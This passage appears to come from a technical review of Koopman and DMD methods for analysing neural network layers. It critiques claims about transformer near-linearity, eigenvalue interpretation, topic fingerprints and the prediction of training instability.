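*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* takes a middle course, with no control and no added observables but a separate matrix for every layer. It also adds a check that would be useful in any version of the method. A regression on $N$ observables returns its full quota of eigenvalues whether or not they correspond to anything in the network. So for each eigenvalue the method goes back to the data and measures how far the supposed eigenfunction is from being multiplied by $\lambda_k$:

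$$r_k = \frac{\lVert \phi_k^\top (Y - \lambda_k X) \rVert}{\lVert \phi_k^\top X \rVert}$$

An exact eigenfunction would score zero, and by default the method discards any eigenvalue that scores above 0.1. To use the same test with EDMDc, one would first subtract the fitted effect of attention, $B\,\Xi$, from $Y$. Otherwise an eigenfunction could fail the test only because attention had changed its value.

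## How well does a linear model predict what the next layer does?

Least squares finds the linear map that best fits the data, but that map may still predict poorly. The simplest test is to compare the predicted state with the true state one layer later. A harder test is to feed each prediction back into the linear model and check whether it is still accurate after many layers. A third is to replace real layers with the linear map and check whether the network still gives the right answers. Experiments on small image classifiers show that a map can pass one of these tests and fail another.

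### Replacing layers in small classifiers

Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024), in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, studied an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier with five hidden layers of 20 units each. They fitted one matrix to map the state at the first hidden layer to the state at the last, and used it to replace everything in between. The replaced part contains all of the network's nonlinear steps, which are ReLUs (functions that set negative numbers to zero). They fitted the matrix on 58,052 training images that the network had classified correctly, and tested it on 10,000 other images.

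| Observables | Number of observables | Test accuracy | Average error in the predicted state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 coordinates and a constant | 21 | 79.71% | 6.62 |
| The same, plus squares and products of two | 231 | 93.54% | 3.23 |
| Coordinates and Gaussian functions | 231 | 94.69% | 2.38 |
| Polynomials up to third order | 1,771 | 95.67% | 2.00 |
| Coordinates and Gaussian functions | 1,771 | 96.01% | 1.32 |

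The original network scores 95.62 per cent. When the dictionary contains only the coordinates and a constant, the whole network becomes linear and its score falls by about 16 percentage points. Adding squares and products recovers most of the loss. Gaussian functions, which are smooth bumps centred on randomly chosen recorded states, do slightly better than the same number of polynomials. The largest Gaussian dictionary scores higher than the original network, but only by 39 images in 10,000.

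These results show that nonlinear observables can make a large difference, but not that the middle of the network is simple, because the matrix is larger than the four layers it replaces. It maps 1,771 observables to 20 coordinates, so it has 35,420 entries, while the layers have 1,680 weights and biases in total. Sugishita and colleagues also tried versions with 20 to 40 per cent as many parameters as the original layers. These reached about 80 per cent accuracy, which was better than deleting the network's smallest weights, but the advantage disappeared once they trained every compressed network further.

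Their most useful result for interpretability is that accuracy can stay high even when the predicted states are wrong. They plot four images that the altered network classified correctly, and for two of them several coordinates of the predicted state were far off. As they added more Gaussian functions, accuracy levelled off while the error in the state was still falling. This happens because a classifier's answer depends only on which of its ten outputs is largest, so many different states lead to the same answer. Task accuracy is therefore a weak check on the predicted states, which matter if one wants to read modes off the matrix.

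*Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2024) uses a dictionary built from time delays, which are earlier values of the same quantity. A delay can supply information that the present value lacks. For example, in the repeating sequence 1, 0, −1, 0, a present value of 0 could be followed by 1 or −1, so no rule that uses the present value alone can predict the next one. But the next value is always minus the value before the present one, which is a linear rule.

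A single layer has one input and one output, so it provides no earlier states to use as delays. Aswani and colleagues add ten trained ReLU layers to supply them, then replace one layer at a time with the linear operator. On MNIST, the best replacement classified 95.8 per cent of test images correctly, against 97.2 per cent for the original, which means 50 per cent more errors (4.2 per cent of images instead of 2.8). On Yin-Yang, a small dataset of points labelled by their place in the yin-yang symbol, the accuracies were 97.3 and 98.4 per cent respectively.

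Without the delays, accuracy was much lower. Since the delays come from nonlinear layers, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the replaced layer was close to linear. It shows that a linear map can replace the layer when other nonlinear layers have computed suitable observables. In *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) use an autoencoder to learn the observables instead.

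Aswani and Jabari, two of the same researchers, have since moved to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Dynamic mode decomposition along depth in vision transformers* (2026) tests whether a low-rank linear operator can approximate consecutive nonlinear blocks, according to Kayal and Dashti's description. The aim is compression, so the operator has to be accurate enough to replace the blocks, but its modes don't have to be interpretable.

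### One matrix for every layer of a language model

Kayal and Dashti measured one-step prediction in seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and three from Meta's Llama 3 family. Their topics were the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. They used a separate rank-100 matrix for each subject, shared by all the layers, and took its dominant modes as the subject's fingerprint.

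Applying the matrix to the true state at each layer gives a prediction of the next state. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true next states, divided by the length of the true next state. Because every prediction starts from a true state, errors can't build up from layer to layer. On Qwen2.5-3B, the error averaged 0.184 over layers and subjects, with individual subjects ranging from 0.121 to 0.207.

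The error varies widely between layers, which the average does not show. Kayal and Dashti report "variance explained" for each layer, defined as one minus the squared relative error. The last column below converts their figures into approximate relative errors.

| Transition in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained | Approximate relative error |
|---|---|---|
| First (token embeddings to layer 1) | −0.04 | 1.02 |
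| Second | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Third | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Last | 0.73 | 0.52 |

An error of 1.02 is slightly worse than predicting a vector of zeros. Four of the 36 transitions, the first three and the last, contribute nearly half of the total error. In all seven models, the quality of the fit is flat across the middle transitions and poor at both ends, and the median variance explained is between 0.987 and 0.998.

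Kayal and Dashti conclude that the interior is nearly linear and that the network's nonlinearity is concentrated at the input and output. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a matrix shared across layers can fail on a layer that is perfectly linear. For example, a network's state could be a single number that the first layer multiplies by 20 and each of the next 35 layers multiplies by 1.02. Every layer is exactly linear, but least squares would give a shared multiplier of about 1.02, because there are many more later transitions and their states are larger. On the first layer, that multiplier would have a relative error of 0.95 and explain only 10% of the variance.

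The poor fit at the input may mean that the first layers are strongly nonlinear, or only that they do something different from the other layers. Fitting a separate matrix to each of those layers would show which is true. Kayal and Dashti propose something similar as future work, with separate operators for blocks of layers. At the last transition, a transformer also normalises the residual stream before turning it into output probabilities. If the recorded final state includes that step, some of the drop to 0.73 comes from the normalisation rather than the last layer.

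### Compared with predicting no change

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the next state resembles the present one. This similarity may explain the high scores in the interior layers. Kayal and Dashti recognise this and include a baseline that predicts no change. On five randomly chosen subjects, the baseline's average error was 0.245, while their matrix's was 0.190, about 22 per cent lower.

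The two look even closer when their errors are converted to variance explained. By Kayal and Dashti's formula, an error of 0.245 corresponds to 0.94 and an error of 0.190 to 0.96, so a model that had learned nothing about what the layers do would still get most of the score. Kayal and Dashti report a lower average over layers, 0.91, because they square each layer's error before averaging, which gives layers with large errors more weight.

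It is more informative to measure how much of the change the matrix predicts. The baseline's error is the change itself, so dividing the matrix's error by the baseline's gives a rough estimate of the share left unexplained. That share is $0.190/0.245$, or 78 per cent, of the length of the change. In squared terms, the matrix accounts for about 40 per cent of the change. These estimates treat averages over layers as if they described a single layer, so the true figures could be quite different.

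Kayal and Dashti report the baseline of predicting no change only as an average over depth, so it is unclear which layers account for the fitted matrix's advantage. If the whole advantage came from the thirty interior transitions, predicting no change would score about 0.97 there, compared with 0.99 for the matrix. If it came entirely from the layers at the two ends, predicting no change would also score about 0.99 in the interior, and the matrix would add nothing in the region where Kayal and Dashti describe the network as nearly linear.

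Kayal and Dashti argue that their result is stronger than linearity near a single state, since one matrix has to fit every prompt and depth. That is true, but predicting that the state won't change is also a single rule for every prompt and depth, and it already does well. In a residual network, it is easy for a single rule to predict well.

A model can also score well by predicting only the average. Variance explained usually means the share of the variation around the mean that a model accounts for, so a model that always predicts the mean scores zero. Kayal and Dashti use a vector of zeros as the baseline instead of the mean. Suppose every state at some layer is a fixed vector of length 10 plus a perpendicular vector of length 1 that depends on the prompt. A model that always returns the fixed vector would score 0.99 on their measure, even though its prediction is the same for every prompt.

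A few very large coordinates could have a similar effect. Suppose one of the 2,048 coordinates is 1,000 and the others are all about 1. A model that gets the large one right and sets the rest to zero has a relative error of 0.045, which corresponds to a score of 0.998. This example is extreme, but language models often have a few coordinates far larger than the rest. Kayal and Dashti describe no check for this, and they don't say which token positions their states come from. They whiten the states before fitting but measure the error in the original coordinates, so the whitening makes no difference here. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before scoring would show how much the large ones matter.

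Kayal and Dashti describe no held-out set for these errors, so the errors appear to have been measured on the same data used to fit the matrix. Each subject's 3,600 transitions come from only 100 prompts, and a prompt's states at neighbouring layers are very similar. A rank of 100 could therefore provide nearly one direction for each prompt, even though there are 36 transitions for each coefficient. Predicting no change involves no fitting, so its error would be the same on new prompts, while the matrix's error would probably be higher. The gap between 0.190 and 0.245 may therefore be smaller on new prompts.

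Kayal and Dashti could easily settle this by using the matrix fit to one half of a subject's prompts to predict the states in the other half. They already split each subject's prompts in two and fit a matrix to each half to compare the resulting fingerprints.

Fits that include attention need a different baseline. Dhor and Chen's method takes the attention block's output as an input, so it is given part of the layer's update to the linear observables. A fair baseline is therefore the current state plus the attention output, which leaves only the MLP block's contribution to predict.

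### What near-linearity means in a residual network

The idea that transformer layers are almost linear predates the Koopman work. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) trained linear approximators for separate components of BERT, an early transformer, and scored each by the average cosine similarity between the true and approximate outputs. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so an approximate output with the right direction but the wrong length still scores 1.

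The best-known claim comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They tested decoder-only language models, including members of the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. Let $X$ hold the states at one layer and $Y$ the states at the next, with one row per state. They subtract the mean from each and scale each matrix to unit size, giving $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Their linearity score is

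$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y} \rVert^2$$

The score is the usual centred variance explained, so a large fixed vector can't inflate it. Each pair of layers has its own matrix $A$, so a single matrix doesn't have to fit every depth. The scores were about 0.99.

Kayal and Dashti cite this as independent support for their own 0.99. However, centring does not remove the advantage from the residual connection. The minimum runs over all matrices, including the identity, so the score can never be lower than the score for predicting no change. If a layer added to each centred state a random vector a tenth as long as the state and unrelated to it, no linear map could predict any of that addition, yet the layer would score 0.99.

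The paper by Razzhigaev and colleagues, which people cite for near-linearity, also contains the best evidence against a strong reading of that claim. When they subtracted each layer's state from the next one and scored only the difference, linearity dropped significantly. They also found that each block's contribution is small compared with the residual stream, which they give as a partial explanation for the high scores.

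Any process changes little between samples if it is sampled often enough. In a film of a pendulum shot at a thousand frames per second, each frame looks almost exactly like the one before. Predicting that nothing moves would be very accurate from one frame to the next, but we would learn nothing from it about the nonlinear law that governs the swing. Likewise, when a network takes many small steps, a linear model can predict each step well even if the path from input to output is very nonlinear.

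A low average error can also include rare large errors. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found a long tail of errors, meaning that the linear map fits most tokens well and a few very badly. They suggest that rare features on a small number of tokens trigger strongly nonlinear processing that matters for the model's behaviour. If this hypothesis is right, the linear fit leaves out the events that interpretability researchers would most like to explain.

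How linear the layers are depends partly on what a model has learned, not just on the transformer's design. During pretraining, the linearity score of the full residual stream gradually fell in all the models for which Razzhigaev and colleagues had intermediate versions. Fine-tuning raised the score computed without the residual part in every case across seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382.

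Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with an added penalty that pushed neighbouring layers' states to point in similar directions. The linearity score fell, although more similar states might be expected to raise it. Performance improved, with a 650-million-parameter model's average on a set of language tasks rising from 43.3 to 46.1. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the model makes up for the loss of variety by doing more nonlinear processing. Centring may also partly explain the lower linearity score. The penalty acts on the raw states, which could become more alike by sharing a larger fixed component, while the score depends only on how states vary around their mean.

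*MLLM-Microscope* (2026), a later tool for studying models that take images as well as text, computes the linearity score between layers both with and without the residuals. Depth-wise DMD would benefit from doing the same, since only the score without residuals measures what the layer adds.

### Do nonlinear observables help?

In the digit classifier, a richer dictionary raised accuracy from 80 to 96 per cent. In Qwen2.5-3B, Kayal and Dashti's kernel fits all did worse than the linear one. They conclude that a nonlinear lift does not help in that model, but the details of the comparison suggest that this particular kernel was poorly suited to the data.

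Kayal and Dashti used a Gaussian kernel, which measures how similar two states are with a function that falls off smoothly with distance. Its main setting is the width, which determines how far apart two states can be and still count as similar. The width is usually set to the median distance between the recorded states. They tried five multiples of that median, with and without whitening.

| Width, as a multiple of the median distance | Error without whitening | Error with whitening |
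|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.92 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 5.66 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 11.83 | 4.66 |

Six of the ten fits are worse than predicting a vector of zeros, which would score exactly 1, and all ten are far worse than predicting no change. The method therefore probably has a more basic problem than its use of nonlinear observables.

The best error is also at the edge of the range tested. Without whitening, the error falls with every reduction in kernel width, down to the smallest. A narrower kernel might have lowered the error further or raised it, but the experiment didn't include one.

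A wide Gaussian kernel can closely approximate linear functions, so it should roughly match the linear fit. However, it also makes all states look almost equally similar, so the rows of the kernel matrix become nearly identical and small numerical errors can greatly change the solution. Kayal and Dashti add a small term to stabilise the calculation, and they note that the matrix may be ill-conditioned. The error of 11.83 with a wide kernel therefore looks like a numerical failure rather than a limit on what nonlinear observables can express.

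Pooling all the layers makes this problem worse. If residual stream vectors are much longer in late layers than in early ones, no single kernel width can suit both. Kayal and Dashti left the states at their original lengths in this comparison, so the kernel had to cover the full range of lengths.

The kernel also doesn't include the present state as a feature, and that is the one thing that works well here. A linear model can predict that little changes by using a matrix close to the identity. A sum of Gaussian functions has to reconstruct the state from its similarities to other states, in a 2,048-dimensional space where most states are far apart. Sugishita and colleagues avoided this problem by including the coordinates in the dictionary alongside the Gaussian functions. A least-squares fit with that dictionary can't do worse than the linear one on the states it was fitted to, since it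 could give the Gaussian functions zero weight.

A fairer test on a language model would keep the coordinates, add the nonlinear observables, fit each layer separately, and measure how much more of each layer's update the fit predicts on new prompts. The digit classifier gives some reason to expect a gain, but its matrix had to approximate four ReLU layers at once, with no residual connections to keep the state close to its previous value. The gain for a single transformer layer could be much smaller.

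### From one layer to many

A linear model that is accurate for one layer may be useless over thirty because its errors accumulate. Suppose each step adds an error one tenth as long as the state, and later steps neither amplify nor shrink it. After thirty steps, the total error is about half the length of the state if the individual errors point in unrelated directions, and three times its length if they all point the same way.

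Kayal and Dashti deliberately leave out multi-step prediction because they want the spectrum of a single step. But people naturally use eigenvalues to predict what happens over many steps. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.9 seems to predict how much of a mode will remain ten layers later. A low one-step error doesn't support that prediction. Testing it would require applying the matrix ten times, without correcting the state in between, and comparing the result with the true state.

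Sugishita and colleagues avoid the build-up of errors by fitting one matrix across all four layers. But the matrix doesn't show what happens at the layers in between, and its eigenvalues describe a jump of four layers instead of one.

Razzhigaev and colleagues replaced the most linear layers of language models with linear approximations, then trained those approximations to match the original network's states layer by layer. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose less than when they removed the layers outright. This shows that a linear map keeps something useful that deletion loses. Because of the extra training, the experiment doesn't test the least-squares fit alone. Razzhigaev and colleagues also point out that a series of seemingly linear blocks can have a nonlinear result, so success with a few layers doesn't imply success with all of them.

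*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports a more optimistic result about how disturbances travel through the network. It approximates GPT-2-large, the second-largest version of GPT-2, with a linear model that has only 32 dimensions. The test was to add a vector to the state at each layer in turn and record how the final output shifted. The linear model reproduced the pattern of shifts across layers almost perfectly on tasks that included detecting toxicity, irony and hate speech. With the number of dimensions held fixed, agreement improved as the language models got larger.

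This is prediction across many layers, but it is more limited for three reasons. The linear model holds within a given context, so it does not have to describe how the network treats different texts. Any smooth function also responds almost linearly to a small enough change in its input, even if the function is highly nonlinear overall. Finally, a profile of how strongly each layer affects the output contains far less information than the states themselves.

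In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025), Jacobs, Fel and colleagues propose that a few distinct blocks, each applied many times, can replace the full set of layers in a trained vision transformer. With just two such blocks, they recovered more than 90 per cent of the accuracy of DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, as measured by a linear classifier trained on the network's output. Because the blocks are nonlinear, the result supports the assumption behind Kayal and Dashti's shared matrix that different layers do similar things, but not the assumption that a matrix is enough to describe them.

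The same paper fits DMD along depth, with separate fits for the class token (which summarises the image), the register tokens (extra positions that belong to no patch) and the image patches. It averages the tokens within each group and scales the average to length 1 at every layer. Scaling removes any growth in the length of the state, which Kayal and Dashti's matrix has to reproduce. Averaging removes the differences between patches, although the next layer's average may depend on them. Even an accurate fit would describe only how the group moves as a whole, and could miss what the network computes about any one part of the image.

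## What are the modes and eigenvalues said to reveal about a network?

Researchers fit linear models to activations in order to interpret the eigenvalues and modes, which requires the models to predict accurately. Some studies assign a meaning to individual modes, such as keeping track of negative words in a film review. Others compare the spaces that many modes span, or count eigenvalues without interpreting any mode. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't support the others. For example, the eigenvalues could predict something about a network even if none of the modes had a meaning.

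### The standard reading of an eigenvalue

The usual interpretation comes from physics and depends on the eigenvalue's magnitude and angle. In Dhor and Chen's version, a mode is amplifying if the magnitude is above 1, decaying if it is below 1, and a transport mode if it is close to 1. A nonzero angle means rotation. In a transformer, an amplifying mode would be something the layers strengthen on the way to the output, a decaying mode would be information they discard, and a transport mode would be information they carry forward for later use.

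Suppose a pair of complex eigenvalues has a magnitude of 0.9 and an angle of 30 degrees. In suitable coordinates, each layer then rotates a pattern by 30 degrees in a plane and shrinks it by 10 per cent. A pattern that starts on one axis of the plane reaches the other after three layers, at 73 per cent of its original strength. After twelve layers it is back on the first axis, at 28 per cent. In a network, this rotation might mean that the layers move information from one set of coordinates to another. A negative real eigenvalue corresponds to a half turn, so the pattern changes sign at every layer.

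What counts as "close to 1" depends on the number of steps. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, the range is 0.90 to 1.05. If the same eigenvalue applied at all 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B, a mode at the bottom of that range would shrink to 2 per cent of its original size, and one at the top would grow almost sixfold. Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, convert the magnitude into a time span, which they call the memory horizon:

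$$\tau = \frac{\log \epsilon}{\log |\lambda|}$$

This is the number of steps after which only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the mode remains. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, an eigenvalue of 0.9 gives 44 steps and an eigenvalue of 0.99 gives 458. A mode with eigenvalue 0.9 would last through all 12 layers of GPT-2 small but vanish early in a 1,000-word text. This assumes that the same map acts at every step, which is not true of a transformer's layers.

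Dhor and Chen tested this interpretation on a quantity they could also measure directly, the norm of the residual stream. The norm grows with depth (by a factor of 4.3 across the analysed layers of GPT-2 small), so a good dictionary should produce a growing mode. When they added the logarithm of the norm to the dictionary, each model had a real mode with an eigenvalue near the measured growth.

| Model | Eigenvalue | Measured growth |
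|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.137 | 1.111 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.107 | 1.077 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.291 | 1.326 |

The numbers are close, but it isn't obvious why they should be. If a layer multiplies the length by 1.1, it adds a constant to the logarithm, so the eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1.1 would be the length, not its logarithm. Even if we accept the result, it supports the standard reading but reveals nothing new about the models, since one can compare the average lengths before and after a layer without computing any eigenvalues.

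### Modes for words and heartbeats

The most detailed claims about single modes come from studies of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector, the hidden state, after each item. Naiman and Azencot (2023), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*, used a method called KANN (Koopman Analysis of Neural Networks) to study two of them. KANN treats position in the sequence, rather than layer depth, as time, so an eigenvalue near 1 means that the network retains something from one word to the next.

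KANN runs DMD on the principal components of the hidden states. A recurrent network applies the same function at every step, so a single matrix is better suited to it than to a stack of different layers. However, the fit has no control term for the words that enter at each step.

The first network was a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a common recurrent design) with 256 hidden units. It classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 87 per cent accuracy on the test set. Naiman and Azencot analysed a random batch of 64 reviews, padded to a length of 1,000, and found four eigenvalues with magnitudes above 0.99. They were 0.9999, 0.9965 and the pair 0.9942 ± 0.0035i. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the memory horizons are about 46,000 steps, 1,300 steps and 790 steps. At the pair's small angle, a full turn would take almost 1,800 steps, so the rotation hardly matters within a review.

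Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues earlier found that such networks keep a running score along a single line, with positive words pushing it one way and negative words the other. Naiman and Azencot argue that the structure has more than one dimension, with modes 1 and 2 tracking positive words and modes 3 and 4 tracking negative ones. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because only mode 1 holds its value over a long review. By the fitted eigenvalues, it takes about 7,000 steps to lose half its strength, compared with about 200 for mode 2 and about 120 for modes 3 and 4. A stricter cut-off than 0.99 would therefore leave one dominant mode.

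As part of the evidence for these roles, Naiman and Azencot gave the network's output layer only the part of each state that belongs to modes 1 and 2, and then only the part that belongs to modes 3 and 4. On all 64 reviews, the first part led to one verdict and the second to the opposite one, so the two pairs do push the output in opposite directions. But a random batch almost certainly contains both positive and negative reviews, so a verdict that is the same for every review can't be used to distinguish them. A fixed component of the hidden state would pass the same test. Any information about a particular review must be in how much of each pair is present.

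The rest of the evidence is visual. Naiman and Azencot shade each word by the eigenfunction's magnitude after the network reads that word. In their examples, modes 1 and 2 rise at "amazing" and "special", and modes 3 and 4 rise at "mess", "waste" and "muddled". Mode 8 highlights phrases in which one word modifies another, such as "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok". The match is incomplete, since "good" does not stand out in the positive example. However, they report that the pattern for the first four modes holds across the whole test set.

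The linear model does not predict these jumps. Under the fitted rule, modes 3 and 4 shrink by 0.6 per cent per word, so a sudden rise at "mess" must come from the word itself, which the fit leaves out. The eigenfunction shows which words have an effect, and the eigenvalue describes how slowly that effect fades.

Padding may explain some of the eigenvalues near 1. Naiman and Azencot note that fewer than 2 per cent of IMDB reviews are 800 words long, so nearly every sequence contains some padding, and most sequences probably contain more padding than text. The fit, as they write it, covers all 1,000 positions. While the network processes padding, its input is constant and its state may soon stop changing. A state that does not change gives an eigenvalue of 1 even if it retains no information about the words. Fitting only the positions that contain text would show how much of the apparent memory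 is not due to padding.

Finding the sentiment directions may not have required analysing the dynamics. The output layer's weights already define a direction in the hidden state that measures sentiment, and plotting each state's position along it would probably highlight many of the same words. In the article itself, Naiman and Azencot compare their sentiment results with the single line from earlier work but not with this simpler method. They do show that replacing the true state with the matrix's one-step prediction leaves the network's classification unchanged over 99 per cent of the time. As with the digit classifier in the previous section, the classifications stay largely the same despite sizeable errors in the state, here about 30 per cent of its length.

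Their second network used LSTMs (long short-term memory units, another recurrent design) to compress a heartbeat signal and rebuild it. They trained it to rebuild normal beats from ECG5000, a set of 5,000 recordings with 140 time steps each. A beat counts as abnormal if the rebuilt signal is too far from the original. To see what the modes contain, they took the final hidden states for 64 normal beats, kept only the part belonging to one pair of modes, and had the network rebuild the signal from that part. Four pairs each reproduced a different landmark of a normal beat:

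- the dip near step 3
- the stretch from step 35 to step 75
- the peak near step 103
- the lower peak near step 133

Naiman and Azencot had compared normal and abnormal signals by eye and judged that these were the places where they differed.

This test is stronger than shading words because it has a static control. The researchers repeated it with principal component analysis (PCA) and kernel PCA, a nonlinear version, and report that neither isolated the landmarks. However, they chose the modes by how much of each was present, not by eigenvalue, so the result does not test the standard reading.

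The printed formula for keeping one pair of modes also wrongly takes the absolute value of every entry in the pair's projector. The projector for a complex pair is already a real matrix, so this step would flip the sign of its negative entries, and the result would generally no longer be a projection. If the code follows this formula, the landmarks come from an altered state and may not belong to the modes.

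Naiman and Azencot also mixed 64 normal beats with 64 abnormal ones and scored how well the two groups separated inside the network. The groups separated less well in the five dominant Koopman modes than in the full hidden state or the first five principal components. They infer that the network represents every beat as if it were normal. But if the full state separates the two groups, the network does represent the difference, and the five modes omit most of it.

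### Topic fingerprints

Kayal and Dashti work with layers as time steps and make no claim about what any single mode represents. They ask whether a set of modes can identify the topic of a text. Each of their 57 exam subjects has its own fitted matrix with 100 modes, which they rank by energy:

$$e_j = \lVert v_j \rVert \, \lVert b_j \rVert$$

Here $v_j$ is the mode and $b_j$ lists the amount of it in every recorded state. The 50 modes with the most energy span a 50-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, which is used as the subject's fingerprint. The subspace is easier to compare than individual modes because it does not depend on their order or scale, and the scale is arbitrary since any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector.

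To compare two fingerprints, one finds the smallest angle between a direction in the first subspace and a direction in the second. One then looks for the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to those already used, and continues until there are 50 angles. The distance combines them:

$$d = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 + \dots + \theta_{50}^2}$$

For example, two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first angle is 0 and their second is the angle between the planes.

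The distance does not use the eigenvalues, so two subjects could have identical fingerprints even if the model amplified all 50 modes for one subject and suppressed them for the other. The fingerprints therefore provide no evidence for the standard interpretation of eigenvalues.

MMLU, the source of the questions, groups its subjects into STEM, humanities, social sciences and other. In Qwen2.5-3B, 41 of the 57 subjects (72 per cent) have a nearest neighbour by fingerprint in the same category, compared with 24 per cent by chance. The fingerprints are also reproducible. Kayal and Dashti split each subject's prompts in half and fitted a fingerprint to each half. They then compared each first-half fingerprint with the second-half fingerprints of all the subjects, and the closest match was the right subject 97 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent by chance. Across the seven models,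 the closest match was the right subject 93 to 100 per cent of the time, and the nearest neighbour was in the same category 63 to 74 per cent of the time.

They also used a separate embedding model to compare the fingerprints with the meanings of the subjects' names. For 75 per cent of subjects, at least one of the three subjects with the nearest fingerprints was also among the three with the nearest names, compared with 16 per cent by chance. Over all pairs of subjects, the correlation between the two sets of distances was only 0.20, so the two measures mainly agree on which subjects are closest to each other.

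These scores depend on using many modes, as one can see by changing the number in the fingerprint:

| Modes in the fingerprint | Nearest neighbour in the same category | At least one of three neighbours shared with the names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Chance | 0.24 | 0.16 |

A single mode does somewhat better than chance on categories but is close to chance on the subjects' names. The evidence is therefore about a subspace and gives no reason to treat any one of the 50 modes as a feature.

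The subspace spanned by all 100 modes identifies topics about as well as the 50 selected modes do, which also suggests that the eigenvectors contribute little to identifying topics. That subspace does not depend on how one splits the matrix into modes. In the version of DMD that Kayal and Dashti use, one gets it by applying the fitted matrix once to the 100 leading principal directions of the recorded states. Most layers change the state only a little, so the subspace is probably close to the one spanned by the principal directions themselves.

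A static method might therefore work just as well. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with a topic's mean state or with the principal subspace of its states, and that these might recover the same structure. Both would be easy to compute from their existing activations. The split-half result is the least surprising, because 50 questions on one subject share a lot of vocabulary. Counting words would probably identify most subjects too. Questions on some subjects also share a format. For example, MMLU's history questions often begin with a long quoted passage.

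Kayal and Dashti's boldest claim is that fingerprints group subjects by how the model computes, not just by what the text is about. College computer science, econometrics and computer security all have machine learning among their three nearest neighbours, although their names suggest others. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may apply a shared form of quantitative reasoning to all these subjects.

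This argument assumes that the names are a good guide to meaning, but often they aren't. High school geography, another of their examples, has high school mathematics among its three nearest neighbours by name, apparently because both names contain "high school". Its nearest neighbours by fingerprint are security studies, public relations and sociology, which seem closer to what geography questions are about. Embedding the questions themselves would be a fairer comparison. If machine learning and econometrics questions are already similar as text, a shared computation isn't needed to explain the grouping.

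Larger models within each family had higher category scores, and across all seven models the scores rose with accuracy on MMLU (a rank correlation of 0.79). Kayal and Dashti treat this relationship as a hypothesis, because they tested only seven models and the weakest one strongly influences the result. The correlation could also reflect better representations of topics in general, which a static method would detect.

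### Predicting failed training runs

*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* uses eigenvalues to predict whether a training run will diverge, meaning that its loss exceeds 50 or the size of its gradient exceeds 500. The researchers pass a batch of inputs through the untrained network and fit a separate matrix to each layer. The risk score is the share of eigenvalues with magnitudes between 0.90 and 1.05, so it does not depend on the modes.

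They argue that layers with many eigenvalues near 1 do little to damp disturbances, so when the learning rate is high, noise from the training updates can persist through the network and destabilise it.

Their main test used 214 runs on a small memory task, in which a model sees pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one of them. The runs differed in how the network normalises its activations (rescales them to control their size). The table gives average shares of the eigenvalues.

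| Normalisation | Runs | Diverged | Eigenvalues near 1 | Eigenvalues above 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 25 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Post-LN | 69 | 0% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| RMSNorm | 12 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SubLN | 12 | 0% | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| None | 84 | 96.4% | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The score's AUROC was 0.995. This is the probability that a randomly chosen diverged run scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one, with ties counting as half. The best baseline, a count of loss spikes over the first 500 training steps, reached 0.758, and the initial gradient size reached 0.621.

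But none of the diverged runs had normalisation, and only three runs without it converged, so checking whether a network has normalisation layers predicts almost every outcome. This rule has an AUROC of 0.989, which lies inside the confidence interval for the spectral score (0.986 to 1.000). It ranks every pair of converged and diverged runs correctly, except that it ties the three converged runs without normalisation with the 81 diverged runs. The score's entire advantage over the rule therefore comes from how it ranks those three runs. A convincing test would need many converged and many diverged runs with the same kind of normalisation.

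The table also goes against the simplest version of the standard reading, in which eigenvalues above 1 mean instability. The networks that diverged had the smallest share of eigenvalues above 1, while DeepNorm's were all above 1 and it never diverged. This is less paradoxical than it seems, because an eigenvalue above 1 describes growth from layer to layer, whereas divergence happens from one training step to the next.

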